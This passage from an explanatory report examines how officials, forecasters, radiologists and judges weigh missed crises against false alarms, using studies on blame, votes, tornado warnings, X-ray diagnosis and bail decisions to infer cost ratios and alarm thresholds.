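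An analyst with the same evidence and an R_P of 10 would have waited for 9.1%, which the model's seven-day forecasts never reached. The threshold gap would have been about 10,000. That figure depends on cost estimates that Blum and Paté-Cornell say they could not find in the records and justify only by their own sense of history. They also report that the alert date is sensitive to the assumed cost of a missed attack.

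The model omits much of what makes such a low threshold hard to sustain. War is inevitable in the model, so an alert can be premature but never false, and a premature alert does not damage the analyst's credibility. In practice, an analyst with a 0.001% threshold would raise alarms about many ports that nobody attacked, and an admiral might well stop reading them. The model also assumes that the analyst warns the principal directly, although Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that in many organisations several layers of reviewers screen warnings first. Any of these reviewers could hold back an alarm that the analyst thought justified. Blum and Paté-Cornell also exclude conflicts between the analyst's preferences and the principal's, and recommend studying them further as a way to understand some intelligence failures.

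## How much blame each error brings: experiments, surveys and votes

The examples so far assumed that a miss brings an official a certain multiple of the blame for a false alarm. Psychologists, political scientists and management researchers have measured parts of that comparison. Most studied misses and asked members of the public, so the blame for a false alarm is the less certain part of R_P.

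### Attacks the government failed to prevent

McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, tested whether people consider how likely a terrorist attack was when they blame the government for it. In principle, 55% of 60 undergraduates wanted the US Department of Homeland Security to budget by balancing the likelihood of attacks against their consequences. Almost none wanted it to concentrate on the attacks that would bring it the most blame.

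In the first experiment, 111 Princeton students rated from 0 to 6 how much they would blame the government for failing to stop attacks on landmarks such as the Empire State Building. The attackers used a hijacked plane, a truck bomb or a rocket launcher, and each attack killed the same number of people. Average blame was 3.50 for the plane, 3.04 for the rocket launcher and 2.90 for the truck. At the end of the session, the students rated how likely each attack was. They rated the truck bomb most likely, at 4.70 out of 10, compared with 3.69 for the plane. The correlation between a student's blame and likelihood ratings was below 0.1 for all three kinds of attack.

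McGraw and colleagues conclude that officials may have to choose between preventing terrorism and preventing blame. The threshold formula suggests a narrower conflict. Even if people blame an official equally for missing a likely attack and an unlikely one, the official has a reason to consider likelihood, because an unlikely attack seldom happens and so seldom brings blame. The official's threshold departs from the social optimum only if the ratio of blame differs from the ratio of losses. If R_P is 10 for a truck bomb and harm to an official's career is proportional to the students' ratings, R_P for a plane is about 12, and the threshold falls only slightly, from 9.1% to 7.7%.

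Half the students read that each attack would kill about 50 people and the other half read about 300, but the death toll made no difference to how much blame they assigned. Blame therefore stopped rising with deaths long before an official would have lost everything they could lose. If a false alarm does society the same harm in both cases and the loss from a miss is proportional to deaths, R_S is six times higher for the larger attack while R_P is unchanged, so the threshold gap is six times wider.

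Blame rises with the death toll when people compare several attacks. McGraw and colleagues showed 115 adults from an online panel 12 scenarios, from a cyberattack to a nuclear explosion, and the average blame for each scenario correlated at 0.80 with its casualty rank. But after a real disaster the public usually has only one event to judge, which is closer to the students' situation.

Experts in weighing probabilities did not do much better. McGraw and colleagues recruited 293 members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose field teaches people to multiply consequences by their probabilities. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, others rated how likely each attack was, and all then rated how much budget priority each should get. The average correlation between an analyst's priorities and their own ratings was 0.63 for blame and 0.23 for likelihood.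 Among analysts with a doctorate and at least ten years' experience, the figures were 0.73 and 0.20.

The worst attacks attract both the most blame and the highest priority, so the correlation between blame and priority doesn't show that the analysts were trying to avoid blame. In the experiment with 12 scenarios, it fell from 0.79 to below 0.36 once McGraw and colleagues controlled for severity, casualties or how upsetting the attack would be.

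In the last experiment, with 180 adults, some participants saw a ranking of the attacks from most to least likely, which the researchers attributed to experts. People who set budget priorities used the ranking, and the correlation between likelihood and priority rose from near zero to 0.67. People who assigned blame ignored it. One reason is that people base blame on results. Hindsight bias makes a past event look more predictable than it was, and outcome bias leads people to judge a decision by how it turned out. However, the groups had only about 18 people each, and the difference between budgets and blame narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level.

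If the result holds, an official can't expect the public to forgive a miss just because the crisis was improbable. The audit trail that volcanologists have proposed might persuade an inquiry but do little to calm voters. McGraw and colleagues suggest appointing some officials for life or for fixed terms, like judges, so that they can't lose their jobs over public anger. This would weaken the penalty for both errors. An official who also cares about the public's losses should then set a threshold closer to the social optimum.

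None of the participants was a policy maker, all the attacks were imaginary, and nobody rated the blame for a false alarm.

### Warnings that came to nothing

McGraw has given an opinion on false alarms, though not a measurement. After Hurricane Irene struck the eastern United States in 2011, McGraw told NPR that officials could "present the worst possible case that people might face". McGraw argued that people are more upset when officials tell them it is safe to stay and the storm destroys their house than when a storm falls short of the forecast. On this view, R_P for hurricane warnings is high, and officials will tend to warn too readily. But Floridians have also demanded compensation for needless evacuations, so false alarms do make some people angry.

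People's tolerance of false alarms seems to depend on the danger. Israel's first public earthquake early warning, which proved unnecessary, came in wartime after a year of near-daily missile alerts. The survey of 1,043 people in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning* found considerable tolerance of false alerts and strong support for receiving warnings even of harmless tremors. Respondents were less tolerant of false earthquake alerts than of false missile alerts. People used to sirens may be unusually tolerant, but this difference suggests that a single estimate of the blame for a false alarm will not apply to every kind of crisis.

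People also differ from officials, and from each other, about what counts as a false alarm. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* reports a survey of 997 residents of Kyushu, in southern Japan. Most counted a warning as a hit if the river reached a hazardous level, overflowed or broke a levee. Some people accept a warning as correct even if no flood follows, so f, the chance that an official gets the blame for a false alarm, is lower than a strict count of floods would suggest.

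The cry-wolf effect has also appeared in the laboratory. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads on nights that might freeze, some of them with advice from a decision aid. One version of the aid recommended salting 45 times, 29 of them false alarms. A more cautious version recommended it 56 times, 38 of them false alarms. Participants trusted the more cautious version less and were less likely to follow its advice, although the effect was moderate. Lost trust harms the official personally only if someone holds it against them.

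People show something like McGraw's asymmetry when warnings conflict. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. When a government warning and an AI warning disagreed, anticipated regret inclined participants to follow the more serious one. They apparently expected to regret ignoring a warning more than taking a needless precaution. But this is regret over their own choice, and they might judge an official differently.

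### Votes for relief but not for preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied how voters respond to real disasters by combining US presidential election results by county from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated relief, which pays for harm that has already happened, from preparedness, such as flood control and training emergency crews. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national trends, to see whether spending in the three years before an election won votes for the president's party.

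Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in the county, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending showed no gain, with a slightly negative estimate, and even the top of its 95% range is only about a seventh of the effect of relief.

The preparedness that voters ignored was valuable. Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage over the next four-year election cycle. If the protection wears out at 6% a year and future savings are discounted at 4%, the total savings are about $15. The standard error on the underlying estimate is large, implying a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first cycle. The figures are also averages, so the next dollar will save less if governments pay for the most urgent projects first. Even so, Healy and Malhotra calculate that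 spending an extra $1 per person on preparedness in the 2000 election cycle ($291 million in all) would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion.

Shortsightedness didn't explain why voters failed to reward preparedness spending, because spending in the year before the election had much the same effect as spending over three years. Nor did low visibility, because voters didn't respond even to the largest and presumably most visible projects. Who received the money did seem to matter. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for shared benefits such as clearing debris. Very little preparedness money goes to individuals, so this explanation is hard to test fully. An alarm also protects everyone in an area without giving money to individuals.

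The results suggest that a president loses few votes over an ordinary disaster. Healy and Malhotra found that damage itself had a small negative effect on the vote, which they could not distinguish from zero, and that the relief that followed won votes back. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was an exception. The federal government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief, but the Republican Party lost heavily in the next two elections. Healy and Malhotra think that heavy coverage of the slow early response may have settled voters' opinion of the administration. The penalty for a miss may therefore be small for most disasters and severe for the few that dominate the news.

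Federal spending shifted toward relief, which voters rewarded. Relief spending rose from $5 a person in the 1988 election cycle to $68 in the 2004 cycle. Preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism, fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told Healy and Malhotra that the shift happened partly because critics of the response to the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on failures to help victims afterwards.

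Other researchers dispute the claim that voters care little about preparation. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who argue that legislators underestimate public support for preparation. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study in which Bechtel and Mannino trace opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information about its advantages, rather than inexperience with disasters. These findings can be consistent with the election results, because people may tell a researcher they favour preparation and still not vote on it. McGraw's undergraduates likewise endorsed a principle that other participants did not apply.

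Voters may also notice preparation when an agency makes it visible. In the late 1990s the federal programme Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in these counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

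### Managers who choose the second-best option

Voters can punish only a few officials directly. Most of the people who raise alarms answer to superiors and colleagues. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) surveyed 950 such people, managers at all levels of a large German public administration. The managers read a description of a defensive decision, in which someone passes over the best option for the organisation to protect themselves. They then counted how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component.

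The managers reported 2.5 defensive decisions on average. About 80% reported at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. The rate was similar at all levels of the hierarchy. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams treated failure as something to learn from and did not look for a culprit, and this correlation (−0.31) was stronger than the one for being able to speak up to a superior (−0.15). Both correlations come from a single questionnaire, so managers who were unhappy for other reasons may have given gloomy answers throughout. Artinger and colleagues think that 2.5 is an underestimate, because people are reluctant to admit to defensive decisions and because superiors who expected embarrassing answers may not have passed on the invitation.

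The managers' own examples suggest that lawsuits and voters matter less than everyday conflict. Of the 298 relevant examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% about giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior colleague they expected to seriously harm the team, because moving the person would have meant a confrontation. Few managers mentioned legal consequences, and managers under the direct influence of local politicians reported no more defensive decisions than the rest. About 13% of the examples were about shortages of staff or other resources, which is not obviously self-protection.

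Defensive decisions don't all push an alarm threshold the same way. A manager who fears a quarrel with a superior may hold back a warning, while one who fears an investigation may issue it too early. Battini and Decarolis, in *Defensive Administration*, include both officials who do nothing for fear of personal losses and those who act differently because of that fear. The German survey counted defensive decisions but not whether they led to too much or too little action, so it gives no estimate of R_P. It does suggest that either error can bring blame from colleagues as well as from the courts and the press.

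A later experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation, varying the leader's apparent authenticity and the team's psychological safety, which is the shared belief that the team won't punish people for admitting mistakes or doubts. Managers chose defensively more often when both were low. An authentic leader made up for a lack of safety but made no difference where the team already felt safe. The researchers estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue, and they call this a first estimate.

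Dedication to the public may not be enough to prevent defensive decisions. *The effects of public service motivation, risk propensity and risk perception* (2022) surveyed 144 German public financial managers and found no significant direct link between their public service motivation and such decisions, but a sample of that size could easily miss a modest link.

### Mispriced errors with no career at stake

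Some errors of judgment would remain even if nobody feared blame. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) tested how well people value warnings when only their own money is at risk. They recruited 207 people, mostly students, at the University of Arkansas. Each received $25 and would lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection. Failing to protect before a black ball therefore costs $15 more than protecting, and needless protection costs $5, so in this report's terms the cost ratio is 3 and the best threshold is a 25% chance of a black ball.

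Participants first chose whether to pay for protection, knowing only the probability of a black ball. When it was 10%, 13% of them paid, and when it was 30%, 70% did. Most were therefore on the right side of the threshold. But 29% started paying at a probability of 15% or less, which suggests risk aversion.

They then received hints about the ball's color from cartoon gremlins. Some gremlins were honest, some always said the ball was black, and some always said it was white. Participants knew how many of each were in the group but not which one was speaking. If the group contained only honest gremlins and ones that always said black, a gremlin who said white had to be telling the truth. Even so, 28% of participants paid for protection after such a hint, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were honest. Knowing that the group could raise false alarms made them doubt an all-clear that was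 certain to be right.

Finally, participants stated how much they would pay for a hint. A hint's value depends on how common black balls are. When 10% of balls are black, a rise of 10 percentage points in the false-alarm rate should cut the value by 45 cents, while the same rise in the miss rate should cut it by 15 cents. When half the balls are black, the false-alarm increase should cut the value by 25 cents and the miss increase by 75 cents. But participants reduced their offers by about the same amount for both errors, however common black balls were. When black balls were rare, they overpaid by an average of 61 cents for hints that gave false alarms but never missed a black ball.

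Ugarov and colleagues considered several explanations, including attitudes to risk and anchoring, but favour a simpler one. They think many participants looked only at the share of unreliable gremlins and ignored which way those gremlins erred. About a third described something like this when asked for their strategy. If the public judges warning systems in the same way, it will at first accept oversensitive alarms for rare dangers, though Ugarov and colleagues suspect that people might lose patience with such alarms after living with them.

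Because the $5 and $20 never changed, the experiment can't show how far people move their threshold when costs change. The older signal detection experiments do address this, and people in them move their cutoffs too little. If the earlier official, with an R_P of 5 and an R_S of 200, moved only half as far from the neutral cutoff as the personal costs would justify, the cutoff would be 1.75 instead of 2.49, and the alarm threshold would be 4.3% instead of 16.7%. The official would catch 60% of crises instead of 31%, and the gap in behaviour would be 9, although the gap in incentives would still be 40. Moving too little protects the public in this case, but it would cause errors if the official's incentives matched society's.

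Experiments on accountability test whether people change their judgment when they have to justify it to someone. McGraw and colleagues cite a review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, who found that accountability can make reasoning better or worse. People may think harder about the options or simply adopt the view they expect their audience to hold. McGraw and colleagues also cite work by Simonson and Staw suggesting that the second response is more common when the audience judges the outcome rather than how the person reached the decision. An official would then raise the threshold if they expected the audience to be angry about false alarms, and lower it if they expected anger about misses, even with the same evidence and formal penalties.

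### From blame to a cost ratio

To estimate R_P, one needs to know how much each error harms the same official, measured in the same unit. Blame ratings don't provide this, even if a survey covers both errors. Suppose people rate the blame for a miss at 5 out of 6 and for a false alarm at 2. Taken literally, these ratings give an R_P of 2.5 and a threshold of 29%. But if a 5 means the official loses the job and a 2 means a week of bad press, the true ratio might be 50 and the threshold 2%. Ratings can show which error people resent more, and whether resentment grows with the death toll, but they can't determine the threshold.

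Votes are a common unit for both errors, so with enough elections one could compare the votes an incumbent loses after a needless evacuation with those lost after a missed warning. Healy and Malhotra's data cover spending and damage but not warnings, so they supply neither figure. Election results are also little help in measuring the blame that falls on duty scientists or public health officers, who never stand for election.

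Researchers could instead ask serving officials how many false alarms on their record would harm them as much as one miss. An official who answers eight has an R_P of 8, with no need to convert ratings into effects on careers. The answer would still be hypothetical, and officials may want to appear more public-spirited than they are. But it would measure the blame they expect, which affects their decisions whether or not the public would impose it. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor argue that legislators underestimate their voters' support for preparation, so the penalty these legislators are responding to may be largely imaginary.

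## Cost ratios inferred from past decisions: X-rays, tornado warnings and bail

Researchers can estimate from officials' past decisions how many false alarms they would trade for one miss, even if the officials don't know or don't want to say. Someone who raises the alarm at a 10% chance of a crisis but not at 9% is treating a miss as about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Economists and meteorologists have done this with thousands or millions of decisions. The inferred cost ratio is the one that would make the decision-maker's choices optimal.

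### From the marginal case to the ratio

The best threshold for a cost ratio R is p = 1/(1 + R). Solving for R gives

R = (1 − p)/p.

A threshold of 5%, for example, implies a ratio of 19. Finding p is hard because it must be the probability of a crisis in the marginal case, where the decision-maker could almost as easily have made the opposite choice.

An official's threshold p is better estimated from the weakest cases that led to an alarm, because averaging over all alarms makes officials look more reluctant to act than they are. Suppose an official has ordered 200 evacuations and 60 of the dangers turned out to be real. Using all 200 cases puts p at 30% and R at 2.3. But many of those cases were obvious, and the official would have ordered an evacuation on much weaker evidence. If only one of the 20 weakest cases was real, p is nearer 5% and R is nearer 19.

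Another way to find p uses both error rates, if they are available. The rates give d′ and the cutoff, and the cutoff gives β, the likelihood ratio at which the official acts. Dividing the prior odds against a crisis by β gives R. For the reluctant official in the earlier example, R is 99/19.8, or 5.

Both methods assume that the official judges probabilities correctly and applies the same ratio to every case. They also need some record of what happened after the official raised an alarm or decided not to, and the response to an alarm often makes it hard to tell whether the alarm was correct. For example, after a doctor gives a patient antibiotics, it may be impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia.

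### Why skill has to come first

Two doctors who see similar patients may diagnose pneumonia at very different rates. One may worry more about missing it, or may read X-rays badly and diagnose more patients as a precaution. For a long time, researchers who studied such differences generally assumed something like the first explanation.

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, separated the two explanations using records of 5.5 million chest X-rays taken in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals between 1999 and 2015. After exclusions, they had about 4.7 million cases and 3,199 radiologists. Hospitals usually assign each X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call, so among patients who arrive at the same place and time of day, the choice of radiologist is largely random. Differences between radiologists' results should therefore come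 from the radiologists rather than from their patients. They counted a miss when a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days.

Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. For each extra percentage point in a radiologist's diagnosis rate, the miss rate was about 0.3 points higher. Differences in preferences alone can't explain this, because if all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Sicker patients could produce the pattern if they tended to go to particular radiologists, and Chan and colleagues did find slight imbalances of this kind. But the relationship was, if anything, stronger in the 44 hospital groups where patients' ages were evenly spread among the radiologists.

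They then fitted a model in which radiologists differ in both skill and preferences. Skill is the correlation between what the radiologist perceives and the patient's true condition, with 1 being perfect. It averaged 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis, and the ratio ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th. At these ratios, the average radiologist diagnoses pneumonia once its probability reaches 13%, and most others do so between 11% and 15%.

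Less skilled radiologists tended to set a lower cutoff on the evidence, but this does not mean that they acted at a lower probability of disease. When a less skilled radiologist thinks an X-ray looks clear, that impression is less reassuring, so a milder sign of disease is enough to bring the probability up to 13%. The table applies the model's formula to a less skilled and a more skilled radiologist with the same cost ratio of 6.71, using the estimated pneumonia rate of 5.1% among patients.

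| | Weak reader (skill 0.76) | Strong reader (skill 0.93) |
|---|---|---|
| True cost ratio | 6.71 | 6.71 |
| Probability threshold | 13% | 13% |
| Patients diagnosed | 11.8% | 9.5% |
| Patients sent home with pneumonia | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Ratio inferred if both are assumed to have average skill | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The last row shows the mistake of ignoring skill. An observer who knew only the diagnosis rates and assumed both readers had the average skill of 0.85 would conclude that the weak reader was much more afraid of missing a case. This false difference, from 5.2 to 7.5, is about as large as the real one Chan and colleagues found between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

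In their simulations, making all radiologists equally skilled would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them the same preferences would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and barely change the variation in miss rates. Forcing every radiologist to use the same threshold would make patients slightly worse off, because the less skilled radiologists would lose their safety margin. Having two radiologists read each X-ray and pool their impressions would close up to 35% of the gap to perfect diagnosis. A ministry whose regional offices raise alarms at different rates might therefore do harm by ordering them all to use the same threshold.

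### What the 6.71 contains

Chan and colleagues use "preferences" for anything that moves a radiologist away from the best threshold for their skill, including personal values, outside incentives and mistaken beliefs about their own skill. The recorded diagnosis also depends on the emergency doctor who ordered the X-ray, who makes the final decision with the radiologist's advice. The cost ratio inferred for a radiologist therefore partly reflects the doctors they work with.

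Radiologists at veterans' hospitals probably have much less reason to fear lawsuits than those in private practice, because patients who sue over negligent care there sue the federal government, not the doctor. They can still face an internal review or lose the respect of colleagues after a bad miss. If lawsuits punish missed diagnoses more than unnecessary prescriptions, private radiologists should have a higher ratio than 6.71. The veterans' data can't test this because they include no private hospitals.

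The figure may be a better guide to how professionals weigh the two errors when lawsuits are a minor concern, but it isn't society's ratio. R_S could be lower than 6.71 because unnecessary antibiotics help bacteria become resistant, which harms future patients whom the radiologist will never meet. It could be higher if radiologists underestimate how much a few days' delay in treatment harms a frail patient.

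### Tornado warnings before and after 2012

The US National Weather Service has a record of every tornado warning since 1986 and whether a tornado followed. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) used this record to infer the service's implicit goals in different periods.

Forecasters gave advance warning of about a quarter of tornadoes in the late 1980s and about two-thirds by the early 2000s. Brooks (2004) attributed the increase to two changes. Detection skill improved in the early 1990s, probably because of new Doppler radar. In the late 1990s skill was roughly constant, but forecasters began to warn on weaker evidence. Because harmless storms are so common, the share of warnings that were false was already high and barely rose, while the share of tornadoes with a warning rose much more.

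In 2012 the trend reversed. From 2008 to 2011, forecasters gave advance warning of about 66% of tornadoes, and about 75% of warnings were false alarms. From 2013 to 2016, they gave advance warning of only 51%. The false-alarm share fell by about 6 points, according to Brooks and Correia (2016), in *Warnings (Tornado) Facts*. The average lead time for tornadoes that had a warning fell from 18.8 minutes between 1986 and 2011 to 15.6 minutes between 2012 and 2016.

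The distribution of tornadoes by strength and duration was almost the same before and after detection fell, and Brooks and Correia calculate that the small differences account for less than a tenth of the fall. They attribute it mainly to a higher threshold, which forecasters adopted without any official change in procedure. The timing fits calls to reduce false alarms after the tornadoes of spring 2011, especially the one that devastated Joplin, Missouri. Severe thunderstorm warnings, which the same offices issue, did not come under that pressure, and their performance hardly changed in 2012. Forecasters also shortened their tornado warnings, typically to 30 minutes where they had often been 45, which reduced lead times and caused some of the fall in detection independently of the threshold.

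The figures for the two periods imply a cost ratio for each. Brooks and Correia assume that a tornado occurs in 10% of the situations in which forecasters seriously consider a warning, or 100 out of every 1,000. In 1,000 such situations, forecasters would catch 66 tornadoes and issue about 197 false alarms at the 2008 to 2011 rates. At the later rates, they would catch 51 and issue about 113 false alarms.

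| | 2008–2011 | 2013–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with advance warning | 66% | 51% |
| Warnings that were false | about 75% | about 69% |
| Detection skill (d′) | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| Implied alarm threshold | 12% | 18% |
| Implied cost ratio | 7.2 | 4.6 |

Brooks and Correia conclude that skill is practically the same in both periods. But forecasters now act as if a missed tornado were 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm, down from 7.2 times in the earlier period. In *The Relationship Between ROC, Performance, and the Quality-Decision Threshold Diagrams*, Brooks proposes plotting skill and the implied threshold together each year so that a weather service could see which of them had changed.

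The weak point of this calculation is the 10% base rate, which is an assumption because nobody counts the storms for which forecasters rightly issued no warning. The rate might also drift over the years, if better radar lets forecasters dismiss storms they once had to consider. Brooks and Correia think rates as low as 5% or as high as 20% are unlikely. At 5%, the implied ratio falls from 9.3 to 5.6 over the period, and skill seems to decline slightly. At 20%, the ratio falls from 4.3 to 3.4, and skill seems to improve. The fall in the ratio is therefore more certain than its size or the ratio's starting value.

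A simpler calculation does not need the base rate. For every 100 tornadoes, forecasters accepted about 15 more misses in exchange for about 85 fewer false alarms. That trade is worthwhile only if missing a tornado is less than about 5.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The counts also contain errors. Weather offices search harder for tornado damage where they have issued a warning, so the record probably omits some weak tornadoes that nobody warned about.

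Later evidence suggests that the change lasted. Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019), in *NWS Tornado Warnings*, analyzed the figures by region up to 2017 and again found significant falls in false alarms and detection beginning in 2012. A Commerce Department inspector general's audit, *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025), found that the weather service met its annual false-alarm target in 9 of the 12 years reviewed after 2011 but consistently missed its annual targets for detection and lead time. At constant skill, forecasters can do better on false alarms only by doing worse on detection and lead time, so the targets imply a cost ratio. Brooks and Correia therefore recommend setting the two kinds of target together.

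### Do false alarms cost lives?

The forecasters may have been right to raise the threshold. In earlier models, people stop responding if too many warnings are false. Simmons and Sutter looked for this effect in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compares American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). With other factors held constant, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. Simmons and Sutter estimate that the national decline in the ratio over the period reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

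Unmeasured differences between areas with many false alarms and areas with few could account for some of the effect. But the result held when Simmons and Sutter measured the false-alarm ratio over different areas and periods.

They also found that false alarms and warning lead times affected casualties by about the same amount. They conclude that the weather service could not have reduced casualties by accepting more false alarms in return for better detection, or the reverse. This is what one would expect if the threshold was already near the best one for saving lives. There, a small move in either direction barely changes total casualties, because the harm from more errors of one kind offsets the gain from fewer of the other.

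This gives some independent evidence about R_S, which can't be inferred from the forecasters' own decisions. It suggests that the threshold gap before 2005 was fairly small, at least if only casualties count. Including the time people spend sheltering from tornadoes that never come would favour a somewhat higher threshold. The evidence is less useful for judging the 2012 change because it ends eight years earlier and the change was large, with detection falling by more than twice as many points as the false-alarm ratio. Brooks and Correia cite other work by Simmons and Sutter that found fewer deaths with lead times of up to 15 minutes and little benefit beyond that, so the drop from 18.8 to 15.6 minutes may have caused few additional deaths. The increase in tornadoes that strike without advance warning is a greater worry, although most of the additional ones were weak.

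### Judges and bail

Some decision-makers have no single threshold to infer. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the trial. Detention is the equivalent of an alarm, so releasing someone who then fails to return to court is a miss, and detaining someone who would have returned is a false alarm. Nobody can observe the false alarm, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a court date. A judge who worries about blame therefore has a reason to detain too many people.

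In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand cases from New York City. By law, judges there had to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, which the algorithm predicted from the defendant's age, current charge and past record. Judges had released almost half of the riskiest 1% of defendants by the algorithm's predictions, and more than half of those released failed to appear. Judges had also jailed many low-risk defendants. In simulations, following the algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to a quarter with the same number of people in jail, or reduced the jail population by up to about 42% with no more missed court dates.

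A judge who assessed risk well and had a fixed cost ratio would release the safest defendants first. A more lenient judge would also release some people riskier than anyone the strict judge released, and the rate at which those people absconded or reoffended would reveal the threshold. But Chan and colleagues note that, in Kleinberg and colleagues' results, crime rose with leniency about as much as if the more lenient judges had picked the extra defendants at random. In that case the marginal defendants are a mixture of safe and dangerous people, and their average risk reveals little about how much the judge minds either error.

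Any single decision can be justified on the grounds that the judge may have known something the algorithm didn't, or cared about things other than court attendance, such as the defendant's job or children. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan tests whether any stable set of preferences could explain all of a judge's decisions together. The test allows for private information about each defendant and any ratio of costs.

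Suppose a judge released some defendants with long records, 50% of whom failed to appear, and jailed some defendants with short records. Nobody can observe whether the jailed defendants would have returned to court, but courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so more lenient judges released many similar people, and the rate at which those people failed to appear puts an upper limit on the jailed group's average risk. If that limit is 25%, the judge jailed people whose average risk was at most 25% while releasing others whose average risk was 50%. A judge who estimated the risks correctly and applied one fixed threshold could not have done this. Because a judge might care more about some kinds of defendant than others, the test compares only people whom the judge has no reason to value differently, and choosing them requires an assumption about what judges may care about.

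Rambachan found that the choices of at least 20% of the New York judges failed this test. An inferred cost ratio would be meaningless for these judges, because the formula would turn errors in judging risk into a preference they may not have. The other judges may also have inconsistent preferences, since the test detects only clear contradictions. Anyone applying the inverse method to officials should run a similar check first, although few kinds of alarm provide nearly as many cases as a city's courts.

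### A ratio needs a benchmark

Even a well-measured ratio does not show whether someone is protecting themselves, because it combines public and personal concerns. Suppose three radiologists have identical X-ray records and the same inferred ratio of 6.7. The first believes that a missed pneumonia is 6.7 times as bad for patients as an unnecessary diagnosis, and ignores blame. The second believes it is only 3 times as bad, but expects a miss to cause personal trouble as bad as another 3.7 unnecessary diagnoses. The third believes it is 20 times as bad, but has colleagues who ridicule overdiagnosis. For this radiologist, the embarrassment of an unnecessary diagnosis counts for twice as much as the harm to the patient, which lowers the ratio to 20/3, or about 6.7. If each is right about the patients, their threshold gaps are 1, 0.45 and 3 respectively.

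Estimating the gap therefore requires a separate estimate of R_S. Chan and colleagues did not have one. To calculate what different policies would do for patients, they set society's ratio equal to the radiologists' average, which assumes that the average radiologist is right. Brooks and Correia write that they know of no work estimating the costs of the two errors for tornado warnings.

A change in the implied ratio over time is a better clue to the effect of blame if society's losses stayed the same. Tornadoes were no less dangerous after 2012, so the fall in the forecasters' implied ratio must have had another cause, such as criticism from above. But after Joplin, forecasters may also have come to believe, as Simmons and Sutter's results suggest, that false alarms were getting people killed. In that case they changed their view of what was best for the public, and fear of blame may have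 had little to do with it.

*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) examines CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill within hours. It uses 1.9 million emergency visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. The paper defines marginal patients as those who had a scan although their characteristics and their doctor's habits made one unlikely. The share of these patients who test positive estimates the lowest probability of a clot at which the doctor will order a scan. This threshold averaged 5.6%, while 6.9% of all scans were positive. It varied widely between doctors, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

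They then worked out the best threshold from medical evidence. A scan costs about $300. Treating a patient whose scan is positive costs about $2,800, and the risk of bleeding from blood thinners adds about $1,700. Treating a real clot lowers the risk of death by 2.5 percentage points on average, which they valued at $25,000, based on $1 million for an older patient's life. About 4% of patients without a clot still have a positive scan.

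If doctors scan 1,000 patients who each have a 6.2% chance of a positive result, the scans cost $300,000. Treating the roughly 62 patients who test positive costs about $279,000 in money and risk. Only about 23 of them have a clot, and treating those 23 is worth about $578,000, almost exactly the total cost of scanning and treatment. The best threshold is therefore 6.2%. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that 84% of doctors order scans below it. The distribution they fit puts the median doctor at about 4.5%, with a few very reluctant doctors pulling the average higher. The median doctor therefore acts at about 0.7 times the optimal odds, a threshold gap slightly on the side of too many alarms.

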